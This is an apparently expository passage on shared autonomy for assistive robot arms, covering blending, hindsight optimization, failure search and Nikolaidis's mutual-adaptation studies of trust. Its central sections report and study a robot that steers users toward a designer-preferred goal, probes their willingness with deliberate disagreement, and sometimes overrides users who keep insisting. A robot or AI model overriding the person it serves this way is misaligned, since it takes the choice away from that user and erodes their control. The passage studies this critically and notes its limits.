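# Stefanos Nikolaidis on human-robot mutual adaptation in shared autonomy

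## How do robots combine a user's commands with their own plans?

In shared autonomy, a person's input and the robot's own assistance together determine how the robot moves. It is between teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly through an interface such as a joystick, and full autonomy, in which the robot needs no input. Engineers have applied it to powered wheelchairs, drones and surgical robots. Much of the research concerns robot arms, particularly those that help people with limited use of their own arms pick things up or eat.

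Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, studies teams in which people and robots adapt to each other. In his 2017 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, he argued that robots should consider the quality of human decisions and sometimes guide people towards better ways of doing a task. His work builds on two standard methods of combining human and robot control, but differs from them in some ways.

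### Why steering an arm is hard

A robot's gripper can move along three axes, rotate about three, and open and close, which gives the user seven quantities to control. An ordinary joystick controls two or three at a time, so the user has to steer some of them, press a button, and then steer the others. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) attribute the difficulty of steering the arm to this mismatch between a limited interface and an increasingly capable robot.

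In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 13 able-bodied people tried to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup with a real robot arm, using a gamepad and watching through a webcam. With plain teleoperation, they succeeded in 34.5% of attempts. But practice and a direct view of the scene matter a great deal, since an expert in the same room as the robot succeeded every time on three other tasks.

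The person and the robot share control because they have different strengths. The person knows which object they want but struggles to place the gripper precisely. The robot can compute a precise path to any object on the table but must infer the person's choice from their joystick commands.

### Linear blending

The simplest way to share control is to take a weighted average of the two commands at every instant:

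command = λ × robot + (1 − λ) × user

Both commands are velocities for the gripper. The blending weight λ is the robot's share of the combined command, so λ = 0 is pure teleoperation and λ = 1 is full autonomy. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation*, describe the general scheme, called policy blending, in which the robot predicts what the user is trying to do and combines that prediction with the user's input through a function with values between 0 and 1. The weight can change from moment to moment. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that the right weight varies with how sure the robot is of its own abilities and of the user's, and from one user to another.

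The method is easy to add to an existing robot and leaves the user with a direct influence on the motion. Its weakness shows when there is more than one good way to go. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead of the gripper. The user steers to the left of it with the command (−1, 1), where the first number is sideways movement and the second is forward movement. The robot's planner has chosen the right-hand side and issues (1, 1). Either command alone would clear the obstacle. At λ = 0.5 the result is

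0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1)

and the gripper runs straight into it.

Changing the weight does not really solve the problem. At λ = 0.9 the command becomes (0.8, 1), which passes on the right, but only because the robot has overruled the user's safe choice. At λ = 0.1 it becomes (−0.8, 1), which passes on the left with almost no help from the robot. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, described this dilemma and proved a general version of it. Linear blending gives the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the user when the user and the robot are each considering only one reasonable path. If either is considering several, the average is in general no longer the best choice, however one defines agreement. Trautman proposed considering all the safe routes and favouring the one closest to what the user seems to want, which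 in the example is the left-hand route. His argument was purely mathematical, and he ran no experiments.

### Hindsight optimization

The second method treats the joystick mainly as evidence about what the user wants. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, introduced it for robot arms. The robot starts with a list of possible goals, for instance the bottles on a table, and a probability for each. Every joystick input then shifts those probabilities. The underlying model of the user is a person who steers more or less efficiently towards one goal, so a push to the left raises the probability of the bottles on the left. The robot then picks the movement with the lowest expected cost:

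expected cost = sum over all goals of p(goal) × remaining cost of reaching that goal

In an invented example, two bottles stand ahead of the gripper, one to the left and one to the right. A step forward lowers the remaining cost by 1 for either bottle. A step to the left lowers it by 1.5 for the left bottle and raises it by 1.5 for the right one. While the user is equally likely to want either bottle, the robot moves forward, because that lowers the expected cost by 1 and a step to the left does not change it. When the probability of the left bottle reaches 0.9, a step to the left lowers the expected cost by 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the robot moves left.

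The main practical advantage of hindsight optimization is that it can help before the user's goal is clear, by assisting with the part of the path that all likely goals share. Methods that predict a goal before assisting have to wait until the prediction is fairly certain.

The method is named after a shortcut it takes, which is to evaluate each movement as if the user's true goal will become known immediately afterwards. Planning properly under uncertainty would mean considering everything the robot might later learn about the user, and that takes too much computation for a robot that must react in real time. Because of the shortcut, the robot never chooses a movement just to find out what the user wants.

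In a 2015 user study, the method made grasping tasks faster, and a later study found the same for feeding tasks. But in simple tasks, users preferred linear blending, which gives them more control.

### A search for failures

Tests with people can cover only a few arrangements of objects and a few styles of steering. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) therefore used a computer to search for situations in which shared autonomy fails. They mainly tested the public code for hindsight optimization, because it had worked reliably in many settings.

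Each scenario consisted of a simulated user and a set of bottle positions on a simulated table. The user steered the gripper to one of the bottles along a straight line of waypoints, and the search could shift each of the five intermediate waypoints sideways by up to five centimetres to imitate imprecise steering. A run ended when the gripper reached the right bottle or after ten seconds. Because the aim was to find failures, slower runs scored higher.

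The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid of scenarios. In one version of the experiment, the axes were the distance between the bottles and the amount of error in the steering. Each cell holds the slowest scenario found so far for that combination. The algorithm began with 100 random scenarios, then repeatedly picked a stored scenario, changed it slightly, and ran the simulation. It kept the new version if its cell was empty or held a faster scenario. Each trial ran 10,000 scenarios, and the table gives averages over five trials. CMA-ES is a standard optimization algorithm that looks for the single worst case.

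| Axes of the grid | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between bottles and user's rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance between bottles and steering error, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance to nearest other bottle and steering error, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

"Rationality" here measures how closely the input matches that of someone heading directly for their goal. The percentages are the share of cells filled, so they measure the variety of situations each search explored, not how often the robot failed. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) explains that random search does poorly because the distances between randomly placed objects cluster around the average, so scenes with very close or very distant objects hardly ever come up.

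When the steering was poor and the bottles stood close together, the robot often settled on the wrong one. It also failed with almost perfect input when two bottles stood in front of it, one closely behind the other, and the user wanted the one at the back. The gripper reached the near bottle on its way to the far one and stopped there, even though the simulated user kept steering towards the far one.

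Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two features of the code. The first is the cost function. The cost is constant until the gripper comes within a fixed distance of a bottle, then falls steadily as the gripper approaches, which helps users line up the gripper for a grasp. But on its way to the far bottle, the gripper passes close enough to the near one for that bottle's cost to start falling. The robot then calculates a much lower cost for reaching the near bottle than the far one, and shifts nearly all of the probability to the near one. When the researchers removed the falling part of the cost function, the robot reached the right bottle, both in this case and in an example with poor steering.

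The second feature is the strength of the user's input. In the code, the final movement is roughly the sum of two velocities, one towards the likely goals and one that follows the joystick. The simulated user pushed more gently when close to a waypoint. If the robot was already confident that the user wanted the near bottle, its velocity cancelled the user's and the gripper stood still. Pushing the joystick fully could overcome this, so a real person would always reach the right bottle eventually, but only by working against a device meant to save them effort. The researchers also reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with real joystick input, so the problem is not limited to the simulator.

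Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggested several remedies beyond changing the cost function. A designer could shrink the low-cost zone when the bottles are close together, penalise movements that leave the robot almost certain of one goal, or allow for users who change goals partway through a task. If the model always leaves some probability of a switch, new input can make the robot reconsider a goal it had almost ruled out. Nikolaidis had already included such switches in his 2017 model of mutual adaptation. They did not test these remedies, and they left open how more cautious assistance would affect users.

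A second experiment compared the two methods with an obstacle in the way. For linear blending, the researchers used a cautious rule from Dragan and Srinivasa's work, under which λ rises with the robot's confidence but never exceeds 0.6. The search generated 20,000 scenarios, and linear blending led to many collisions, some with a nearly perfect user. They occurred when the user and the robot headed for opposite sides of the obstacle, as Trautman had predicted. Hindsight optimization had almost no collisions, because in this test the robot's own plan determined the motion and the joystick served only as evidence of the user's goal. It was also faster in the runs without a collision, averaging 6.70 seconds against 7.95 for linear blending. The comparison somewhat favored hindsight optimization, since there was only one goal and the robot could not guess wrong. Even so, when the goal was directly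 behind the obstacle, the robot sometimes wavered until time ran out.

### Newer systems

Large pretrained models have since changed both how robots guess a user's goal and what they contribute to the shared control. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list of goals with a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. The model lists what the user might plausibly want to do in the scene and picks the most likely option based on the robot's recent movements. In one example, a user moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop is closer, but the pot is the common-sense destination. The system queries the model several times in parallel and offers help only when enough of the answers agree. The user then confirms or rejects the suggestion with a key press, and the robot carries out the step by itself only if the user confirms.

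In a study, 13 able-bodied participants completed 88.9% of tasks with Casper and 76.4% with unassisted teleoperation. Two older methods of inferring goals did worse than no assistance, at 40.3% and 45.0%. When a robot confidently helps with the wrong thing, the user has to spend time and effort correcting it.

SAPS takes the other route and goes back to blending. The robot's half of the command comes from a pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. This policy often failed when left to itself in unfamiliar scenes, with a success rate of 8.3% on the real arm. The user steps in to correct it, and the system makes no attempt to infer what the user intends. Zhou and colleagues tried three rules for the weight. All of them give the robot full control while the user does nothing:

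- **Takeover** sets λ to 0 as soon as the user touches the controls. It succeeded in 77.4% of attempts on the real arm.
- **Equal blending** sets λ to 0.5 whenever the user is active, and succeeded in 64.3%.
- **Cosine weighting** raises λ when the two commands point the same way and lowers it when they conflict. It succeeded in 67.2%.

All three did much better than teleoperation's 34.5%, and the user had to steer for less than half of the time. But in the obstacle example, the commands (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are at right angles, so the cosine rule gives a weight of exactly 0.5 and the gripper would again go straight ahead into the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both equal blending and cosine weighting can cause such collisions. If the commands are directly opposed, the cosine rule gives the user almost all the control, so the user can at least back the arm out the way it came.

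A man with quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots finished tasks about 16% faster with SAPS, but he still ranked plain teleoperation first, both in simulation and on the real arm. He is only one user, and he was unusually skilled and had no training with the new system.

Casper and SAPS both take the user's goal as given. Casper uses common sense to rule out some actions, such as pouring pasta onto a laptop, but it does this to infer what the user wants, and the user makes the final decision with a key press. In SAPS, corrections go only from the user to the robot.

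### The assumption that the user is right

In 2017, Nikolaidis and colleagues objected that existing methods assume the user is "always right" about the choice of goal, when people are often wrong. A user may steer the gripper towards an unstable grasp, so that the object slips out when the arm lifts it. A user stacking objects may put a heavy item on top of a fragile one.

More accurate inference does not help in such cases. The formula for hindsight optimization includes how likely the user is to want a goal and how hard that goal is to reach, but not whether the goal is good. Once the robot is certain that the user wants the unstable grasp, the best movement under the formula is the quickest route to it. Linear blending has the same problem, because the robot's part of the command aims at whatever goal it thinks the user has chosen. Nikolaidis proposed that a robot that knows of a better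 goal should try to lead the user there, but give way if the user insists.

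## How does the robot decide whether to guide the user or give way?

Nikolaidis and colleagues built their 2017 model around a table with two bottles. The user steers a robot arm towards the left bottle, but the designer has given the right one a higher reward, for instance because the left bottle is too heavy or the robot is less sure of its position. The right bottle is therefore the optimal goal by the designer's standard, but the user may not want it. The robot has to estimate from the joystick input which bottle the user wants and how willing they are to switch.

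### A user who can change goals

Hindsight optimization assumes that the user has one goal throughout. To guide the user, the robot needs a model in which its movements can change that goal. Nikolaidis used the bounded-memory adaptation model (BAM), which he, Kuznetsov and colleagues had introduced in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* for a person and a robot carrying a table together. BAM draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. In BAM, a person reacts only to the last k steps.

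The model describes behaviour in terms of modes. A mode is a way of acting that leads to one particular goal, so the bottle task has two. Many paths lead to the same bottle, and treating each path as a separate mode would take too much computation, so the model defines a mode as a set of probabilities for moving left, right or forward from each position.

At each step, the user guesses the robot's mode from its last k movements. The score for each bottle is

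score = p(move 1 | bottle) × … × p(move k | bottle)

and dividing each score by their sum gives the probability that the user assigns to that bottle. In an invented example, a robot heading for the right bottle steps to the right 40% of the time, and one heading for the left bottle does so 10% of the time. After one step to the right, a user with k = 1 thinks the robot wants the right bottle with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. With k = 2, two such steps in a row raise this to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.01), or about 94%. A step straight ahead from the starting position is equally likely in both modes, so it leaves the user at 50%.

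The user then either switches to the robot's mode, with probability α, or stays with their own, with probability 1 − α. Nikolaidis calls α the person's adaptability. It ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches as soon as they see the robot doing something else. Because the user may be unsure what the robot is doing, the actual chance of a switch is α multiplied by the probability they assign to the robot's goal being the other bottle. A user with α = 0.75 who is 80% sure of that goal has a 60% chance of switching.

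### Estimating adaptability

The robot cannot observe α or the user's goal directly. It therefore keeps a probability for every combination of the two. With five possible values of α and two bottles, there are ten combinations. After each joystick input, the robot multiplies two quantities for each combination and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

- the probability of that input from someone who wants that bottle
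- the probability that a user with that α would now want that bottle, given what they probably wanted before and how the robot has just moved.

The robot has to estimate the two together because joystick input is noisy. People overshoot and sometimes push the wrong way, so a push to the right may be a slip or a change of mind. The robot divides the probability between these explanations until later input shows which is right.

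For simplicity, suppose that the user and the robot always recognise each other's mode correctly. The robot starts by giving all five values of α equal probability and visibly heads for the bottle on the right. If the user insists on the left one, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, the chance that a user with that α would insist. If the user switches, it multiplies by α instead.

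| | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| User insists once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| User insists twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| User switches at the first step | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The robot's estimate of the user's adaptability changes a lot after a single reaction. If the user insists on their own mode a second time, the estimate changes much less than it did the first time. With real joystick input, the estimate changes more gradually because the robot is never certain that it has identified the user's mode correctly.

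### Why disagreement needs a penalty

In the earlier table-carrying task, the robot had a practical reason to give way. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a person and a robot who have to turn a table before taking it through a door. The robot's sensor has a clearer view of the exit if the robot faces the door, but the person may prefer the opposite arrangement. If the two turn the table in opposite directions, it does not move. The robot earns a reward only when the table reaches one of the two final positions, and later rewards count for less. If the person never yields, the robot can earn a reward only by giving way.

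This reason doesn't apply with a joystick, because the user's input is only evidence of what they want and the robot alone moves the arm. The robot can take the bottle on the right even if the user pushes left the whole way. A robot that simply maximised its reward would therefore ignore the user.

Nikolaidis and colleagues solved this by adding a disagreement penalty, C. At every step before the gripper reaches a bottle, the robot loses C multiplied by the probability that, from the user's point of view, it is pursuing a different goal from theirs. The penalty represents the risk that users will lose trust in a robot that overrules them and stop using it. It depends on how the movement looks to the user, so an ambiguous movement incurs a smaller penalty than one clearly aimed at a different goal.

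In the experiments, the robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, with a penalty of 0.32 for each fully visible disagreement with the user. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, four such disagreements lose 1.28 points, more than the one point gained by reaching the better bottle, so the robot should give way if the user is certain to insist. But three disagreements lose only 0.96, so a robot close enough to the better bottle still scores higher by overruling the user.

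The same numbers determine how adaptable a user must be for guidance to be worthwhile. If there is no limit on the number of steps, a user who switches with probability α after each visible disagreement will disagree 1/α times on average. The expected loss from guiding them is 0.32/α points, which is less than one point when α is above 0.32. This loss is 0.64 points at α = 0.5 and 1.28 at α = 0.25. However, the robot does not know α and can learn about it only by seeing how the user reacts.

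### Planning with incomplete knowledge

Nikolaidis and colleagues treated this decision as a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a method for planning when some facts are visible and others must be inferred. The visible facts are the gripper's position and the robot's own recent movements. Before the task, a program called SARSOP computes an approximate policy for getting the highest expected total reward over the whole task. The policy lists a movement for each situation and each set of probabilities about the inferred facts. During the task, the robot updates its probabilities after every input and makes the movement given by the policy.

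The researchers added an exception so that the robot and the user don't disagree needlessly about the route. When the robot is confident that they are both heading for the same bottle, it copies the joystick input.

Unlike hindsight optimization, this kind of planning accounts for what the robot will learn from the user's next reaction, so the robot may choose a movement partly to test the user. In an example from Nikolaidis's summary of his work, the arm first moves straight ahead, between the two bottles, while the user pushes left. If the user keeps pushing left, the robot concludes that they are unlikely to adapt and follows them. If they change their input to match the robot's movement, it leads them to the bottle on the right.

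Moving straight ahead tests the user at a lower expected penalty, 0.16 instead of 0.32, because the user gives each bottle a probability of 50%. The gripper also gets closer to both bottles and can turn left without going back if the user proves stubborn. But the user has less reason to switch, so the robot learns less if they insist. In the simplified calculation above, insisting after a step straight ahead lowers the mean estimate of α from 0.5 to only about 0.42, compared with 0.25 after an obvious move to the right.

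The robot might also test someone who is already following the best path. In the table-carrying paper, Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that some tasks have several stages, and that disagreement may do little harm in one stage and a lot in another. The robot might then disagree with the person in the less harmful stage to learn how they react before the more harmful one.

The model includes two simpler kinds of robot as special cases:

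- **One-way adaptation**, in which the robot always helps with the goal it thinks the user has. This follows from fixing α at 0 and giving both bottles the same reward. The robot then expects no one to switch and has nothing to gain from disagreeing.
- **The fixed policy**, in which the robot always goes to the optimal goal. This follows from fixing α at 1, so that the robot always expects the user to switch at the next step, or from removing the penalty.

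Mutual adaptation lies between these two extremes.

### Simulated users

Nikolaidis and colleagues first tested the policy on simulated users who initially wanted the left bottle. Over 1,000 runs, the robot reached the right bottle more often with more adaptable users. But it also reached the right bottle with some users with α = 0, who never change their minds. These users sometimes began by pushing forward, which is a reasonable way to approach either bottle. By the time the robot had inferred that they were stubborn, it was already close to the right bottle and carried on, presumably because the penalty for the few remaining steps was smaller than the extra point. The policy therefore does not guarantee that insistent users get the bottle they want, and users whose early input is ambiguous are less likely to get it.

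The results also depend on the size of the penalty. In his thesis, Nikolaidis repeated the simulations with different penalties, using 10,000 runs. Below 0.32, the robot ignored the user completely. At 0.45 or more, it nearly always followed them, though a few adaptable users still ended up at the right bottle because they took a movement straight ahead as a sign that the robot was aiming for it and switched. The robot therefore balances guiding and giving way only within a narrow range of penalties, and the experiments used the smallest one at which it responded to the user at all.

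The four-step calculation would put the lower limit at about 0.25, since four disagreements at that penalty add up to exactly one point. The actual limit is higher, probably because the robot can reach the right bottle while visibly disagreeing with the user for fewer than four steps. A designer would therefore have to simulate each new task to find a suitable penalty. Nikolaidis suggested letting the penalty vary during a task, or replacing it with an explicit estimate of the user's trust, but left both for later work.

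### How much the user remembers

The best value of k depends on the task. For table carrying, the researchers first tried k = 1 in an online pilot study with 30 people. Most were satisfied with the robot, but in 23% of the runs the robot and the participant kept switching back and forth, like pedestrians who step the same way in a narrow street.

The problem arose when both gave way at once. Suppose the person insists on their own direction. The robot then adopts that direction, but at the same moment the person tries the robot's original one, so they still disagree. The person then goes back to their first choice. Since the robot has just tried that direction, a model with k = 1 counts the person's return to it as adaptation and raises the estimate of α. The robot therefore insists on its own preferred direction, even though the person is insisting on theirs. With k = 3, the model also uses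 the earlier steps, so the estimate falls and the robot gives way.

The main table-carrying experiment therefore used k = 3. For the joystick task, k = 1 was enough, because most people who changed bottles did so in response to the robot's latest movement.

A longer memory makes planning harder, because the robot has to distinguish every possible sequence of the last k movements. With three possible movements, there are 3 sequences for k = 1, 27 for k = 3 and 243 for k = 5. The joystick model had 520 states (52 combinations of position and recent movement × 2 goals × 5 values of α), and the table-carrying model had 3,670. SARSOP can handle hundreds of thousands of states, and adding goals or shortening the time steps increases the number of states only proportionally. But a large k also makes the robot slower to respond when someone changes their behaviour.

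### When willingness changes

The joystick model assumes that α stays the same throughout the task. The robot updates its estimate of α as evidence comes in, but the model cannot represent a user who loses patience or gradually comes to trust the robot.

People's willingness to yield also seems to depend on their experience with the robot. In an online experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, participants first carried a table with the robot and then met it in a hallway, where one of them had to step aside. Of those who had not yielded while carrying the table, 79% did not yield in the hallway either, but only half of those who had yielded did so again. The people who had not yielded had seen the robot give way, and many expected it to do so again. BAM does not include such expectations. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave in much more complex ways when they think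 about a long history or about what the other side believes, as in poker.

In his thesis, Nikolaidis relaxed the assumption for robots that speak, so that a remark such as "I think I know the best way of doing the task" could change the person's α. He used a separate probability, called compliance, for whether the person follows a direct command, because someone who resists a robot's movements may still do what it asks.

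Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, let resistance grow over time. A person and a robot carry an object through gaps between obstacles, and the robot leads at first. Each step that probably goes against the person's preferred route adds to a total of accumulated discomfort, and stubbornness rises exponentially with that total:

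stubbornness = initial stubbornness × exp(discomfort / tolerance)

As stubbornness rises, the robot gives more weight to the person's likely preferences when choosing a route. Once stubbornness passes 1, the person takes over and leads until the end. To estimate tolerance, the researchers showed 20 people videos of the robot leading and asked when they would stop following it.

In simulations, this reduced a combined measure of the chosen routes' distance and collision risk, compared with following the person from the start. In one of the four environments, the measure fell by 22% for a person of medium tolerance but by only 3% for an impatient one. In an example from that environment, the robot succeeded because the team was so far along its route when the person took over that the person preferred it too. The stubborn simulated users in the bottle task similarly ended up at the robot's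 choice because of where they already were.

The exponential formula is a plausible account of lost patience, but no one has tested it with people carrying a real object. It also does not allow a person to become more willing to follow, and its estimate does not respond to signs of resistance during the task. BAM does respond to the person's actions, so the two approaches have complementary weaknesses.

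Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, do update their estimate continuously, but they estimate how far ahead the user reasons. Their robot has five models of the user. In the simplest, the user ignores the robot. In each of the others, the user assumes that the robot reasons slightly less far ahead than they do. Every fraction of a second, the robot compares the actual movement with each model's prediction and gives more probability to the models with smaller errors. A forgetting factor can reduce the weight of old errors, which would help if the user's behaviour changes.

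However, the researchers set this factor to 1 in their tests, so the robot forgot nothing. They tested only simulated users, whose behaviour came from the same five models. On a simulated two-joint arm, the robot identified the most common type of behaviour in all three cases, but often with little confidence. After a minute, it assigned a 36% probability to a type that the simulated user followed 83% of the time. The method also assumes that the robot knows the user's goal and that the goal never changes. It could help a robot predict how someone will steer, but it does not estimate whether they would accept a different bottle.

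## Did people follow the robot, and did they still trust it?

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their model on 51 people, who used a joystick to clear two bottles off a table with a real robot arm. After two practice sessions, each participant chose which bottle the robot should grab first. The researchers then made the other bottle the optimal goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three versions of the robot.

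| Version | People | What the robot did | People who ended up at the other bottle at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 18 | Always went to the optimal goal | 18 |
| Mutual adaptation | 16 | Guided people who were willing to switch and followed the rest | 12 |
| One-way adaptation | 17 | Helped with whichever goal the person seemed to want | 2 |

In the last trial, 9 of the 16 people in the mutual-adaptation group ended up at the other bottle. Three more had done so in an earlier trial but finished with their own choice. In interviews, only one of the people who changed bottles gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. People also rarely changed their minds when the robot simply helped them, so its movements probably caused most of the switches.

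### What counted as good performance

The researchers measured performance by the average reward over the three trials, with 11 points for the optimal bottle and 10 for the other. The fixed policy always scored 11. Judging by how many people switched, the average was between 10.25 and 10.69 for mutual adaptation and at most 10.12 for one-way adaptation. The fixed policy did significantly better than mutual adaptation (p < 0.001), which did significantly better than one-way adaptation (p = 0.001).

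But the bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the researchers counted one as "optimal" only because the participant had not picked it. They meant this to represent cases in which, for example, the robot would drop one of the bottles. In the experiment, the score measured how often people complied with a reward the researchers had assigned. It does not show that the team did the task better in a way the participants would recognise.

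The paper does not discuss this limitation, which could bias the results in either direction. Participants had little reason to care which bottle went first, so they may have given up their choice more easily than someone who wants a particular drink. But they also could not see any advantage in the robot's choice, and people might follow a robot more readily if their own choice would obviously lead to a dropped bottle.

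### Did mutual adaptation preserve trust?

After the three trials, participants rated how much they agreed with two statements about trust, including "The robot was trustworthy," on a five-point scale. Trust ratings averaged 3.94 under mutual adaptation, significantly higher than under the fixed policy (p = 0.010). Ratings of how well the person and the robot had worked together averaged 3.91, also higher than under the fixed policy (p = 0.017).

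One-way adaptation received the highest trust ratings, as the researchers had predicted, but the difference from mutual adaptation was not statistically significant. They concluded that mutual adaptation kept trust high, and Nikolaidis later described the ratings as "comparable".

Finding no significant difference in trust does not show that trust was equal. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026), it can mean either that there is no important difference or that the study was too small to detect one. Researchers can use an equivalence test to distinguish these cases. They first decide the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction.

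Nikolaidis and colleagues did not report an equivalence test of trust for the joystick experiment, and their groups were probably too small to show equivalence. The average trust score under mutual adaptation had a standard error of 0.18. If the ratings under one-way adaptation varied about as much, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be the observed value plus or minus roughly half a point. The experiment could easily have missed a half-point loss of trust. To show equivalence within half a point, the two averages would have had to differ by less than about 0.1.

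The comparison with the fixed policy has a different problem, because the researchers warned only the two adaptive groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. People without this warning may have thought that the joystick was broken or the robot was malfunctioning, which could explain some of the difference in trust. The researchers do not consider this possibility in the paper. The warning cannot explain why more people switched under mutual adaptation than under one-way adaptation, because both groups received it.

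Three trials are also too few to test whether people will stop using a robot that overrules them, which is the concern behind the disagreement penalty. Participants had no other way of doing the task and did not have to keep using the robot afterwards. The paper gives only one average trust score for the whole mutual-adaptation group, which combines people who followed the robot with people who got their own way.

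### Carrying a table online

Some of the better evidence on trust comes from a separate study of the table-carrying task. Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 69 people online, who watched videos of a robot called HERB and clicked buttons to choose which way to turn the table. To encourage people to prefer the worse arrangement, the researchers told them the table was already turned slightly in that direction. They excluded anyone who preferred the robot's arrangement from the start.

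One group worked with a mutually adaptive robot and another with a robot that followed a fixed policy. A third group used cross-training, which Nikolaidis and Shah adapted from human team training in *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013). In cross-training, the person and the robot first do the task in their normal roles while the robot records what the person does in each situation. They then swap roles, and each time the person takes an action in the robot's role, the robot adds a fixed amount to the reward for that action in that situation. The robot then computes a new plan from what it learned in both phases.

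Cross-training is a strong alternative. Nikolaidis and Shah compared it with a standard method in which the person rates each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. In their experiment, 36 people trained a robot to drill screws that the people had put in place. After cross-training, the person and the robot spent 71% more time moving at the same time, and the person spent 41% less time idle. People also trusted the robot more.

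In the table-carrying study, 57% of people switched to the robot's arrangement under mutual adaptation, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). This is not very surprising, because a cross-trained robot is meant to learn what people want, while a mutually adaptive robot sometimes tries to change it. Switching was also one way to finish the task, since the table did not move while the person and the robot disagreed.

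The researchers compared the ratings with a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one method is worse than another by more than a set margin, in this case half a point on a five-point scale. Mutual adaptation passed for trustworthiness, the quality of the robot's actions and the quality of the collaboration. It also passed for satisfaction with the robot's performance and for the robot's perceived intelligence, but those two results were no longer significant after a correction for running several tests.

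This supports the claim about trust better than the joystick experiment does, although participants were clicking buttons for 50 cents and never worked with the robot in person. Trust was also higher than under the fixed policy, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and satisfaction did not differ significantly. Under mutual adaptation, people's trust had almost no correlation with the robot's estimate of their adaptability, so there was no sign that those it led to a different arrangement trusted it less.

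*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a later experiment with 151 people and the same task. With a silent, mutually adaptive robot, 60% of people switched to the robot's arrangement, close to the earlier 57%. When the robot could also tell people which way to turn the table, all of them switched, and their trust was within half a point of the silent group's, based on an equivalence test.

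A third version of the robot could say that it thought it knew the best way. With this robot, 79% of people switched, which was not significantly more than with the silent one. Several participants doubted the claim, and one said the robot "thinks that he knows better than me." The trust ratings failed the equivalence test, and the researchers concluded that this robot had not retained people's trust. However, failing the test does not prove that trust fell.

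### People learn that the robot gives way

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people who saw the robot adapt to them to trust it more and then be more willing to follow it. They tested this with 43 people who carried the table four times. After two rounds, the researchers reset the robot's estimate of each person's adaptability so the robot would try to lead them again.

Trust rose among the people who had insisted on their own way in the first two rounds, but only 13% of them switched to the robot's arrangement in the next two. Everyone who had already followed the robot continued to do so. Overall, the share who followed it went from 47% to 53%, which was not a significant change.

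At the start of the experiment, people who trusted the robot more and had less confidence in themselves were more likely to follow it. When the robot gives way to someone, it seems to raise both their trust in the robot and their confidence in themselves, which have opposite effects on whether they follow it. The people who had insisted on their own way had just completed the task that way, so they had good reason to think it would work again.

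The hallway experiments suggest that people also learn what to expect from the robot. When 65 people met the robot only in the hallway, where it tried to take their preferred side, 48% moved out of its way. In the experiment described earlier, another 58 people carried the table with the robot first. Most of those who insisted on their own way with the table did so again in the hallway.

One participant who expected the robot to yield wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." The people who had followed it with the table had never seen it yield, so they had less evidence about whether it would. Of those who followed the robot with the table but not in the hallway, 29% gave a reason specific to the hallway, saying that they were already on the correct side because people should walk on the right.

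These results are hard to reconcile with α as a stable personality trait. In the hallway, 50% of the people who had followed the robot with the table gave way, almost the same as the 48% of people who had not met the robot before. Only 21% of those who had insisted with the table gave way. If α were stable, people who had followed the robot once should have been more likely than newcomers to follow it again, because the first task would have filtered out many of the stubborn ones. Nikolaidis and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it involves separate groups of people, but it fits their explanation that seeing the robot yield encourages people to insist.

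Behaviour in the first task weakly predicted behaviour in the second, explaining about 12% of the variation. It is therefore safer to treat α as a description of how someone is likely to react in the current task, given what they have seen the robot do. The researchers suggested that people become less adaptable as they see the robot as more adaptable, but left this for later work. If they are right, a robot that yields to keep people's trust may gradually lose its ability to guide them.

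### Adapting to the robot without accepting its goal

People can also change how they steer without changing what they want. For *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The robot's "assistance" was designed to move the gripper towards three arbitrary points that formed a triangle around the cups, and it had no information about the cups themselves.

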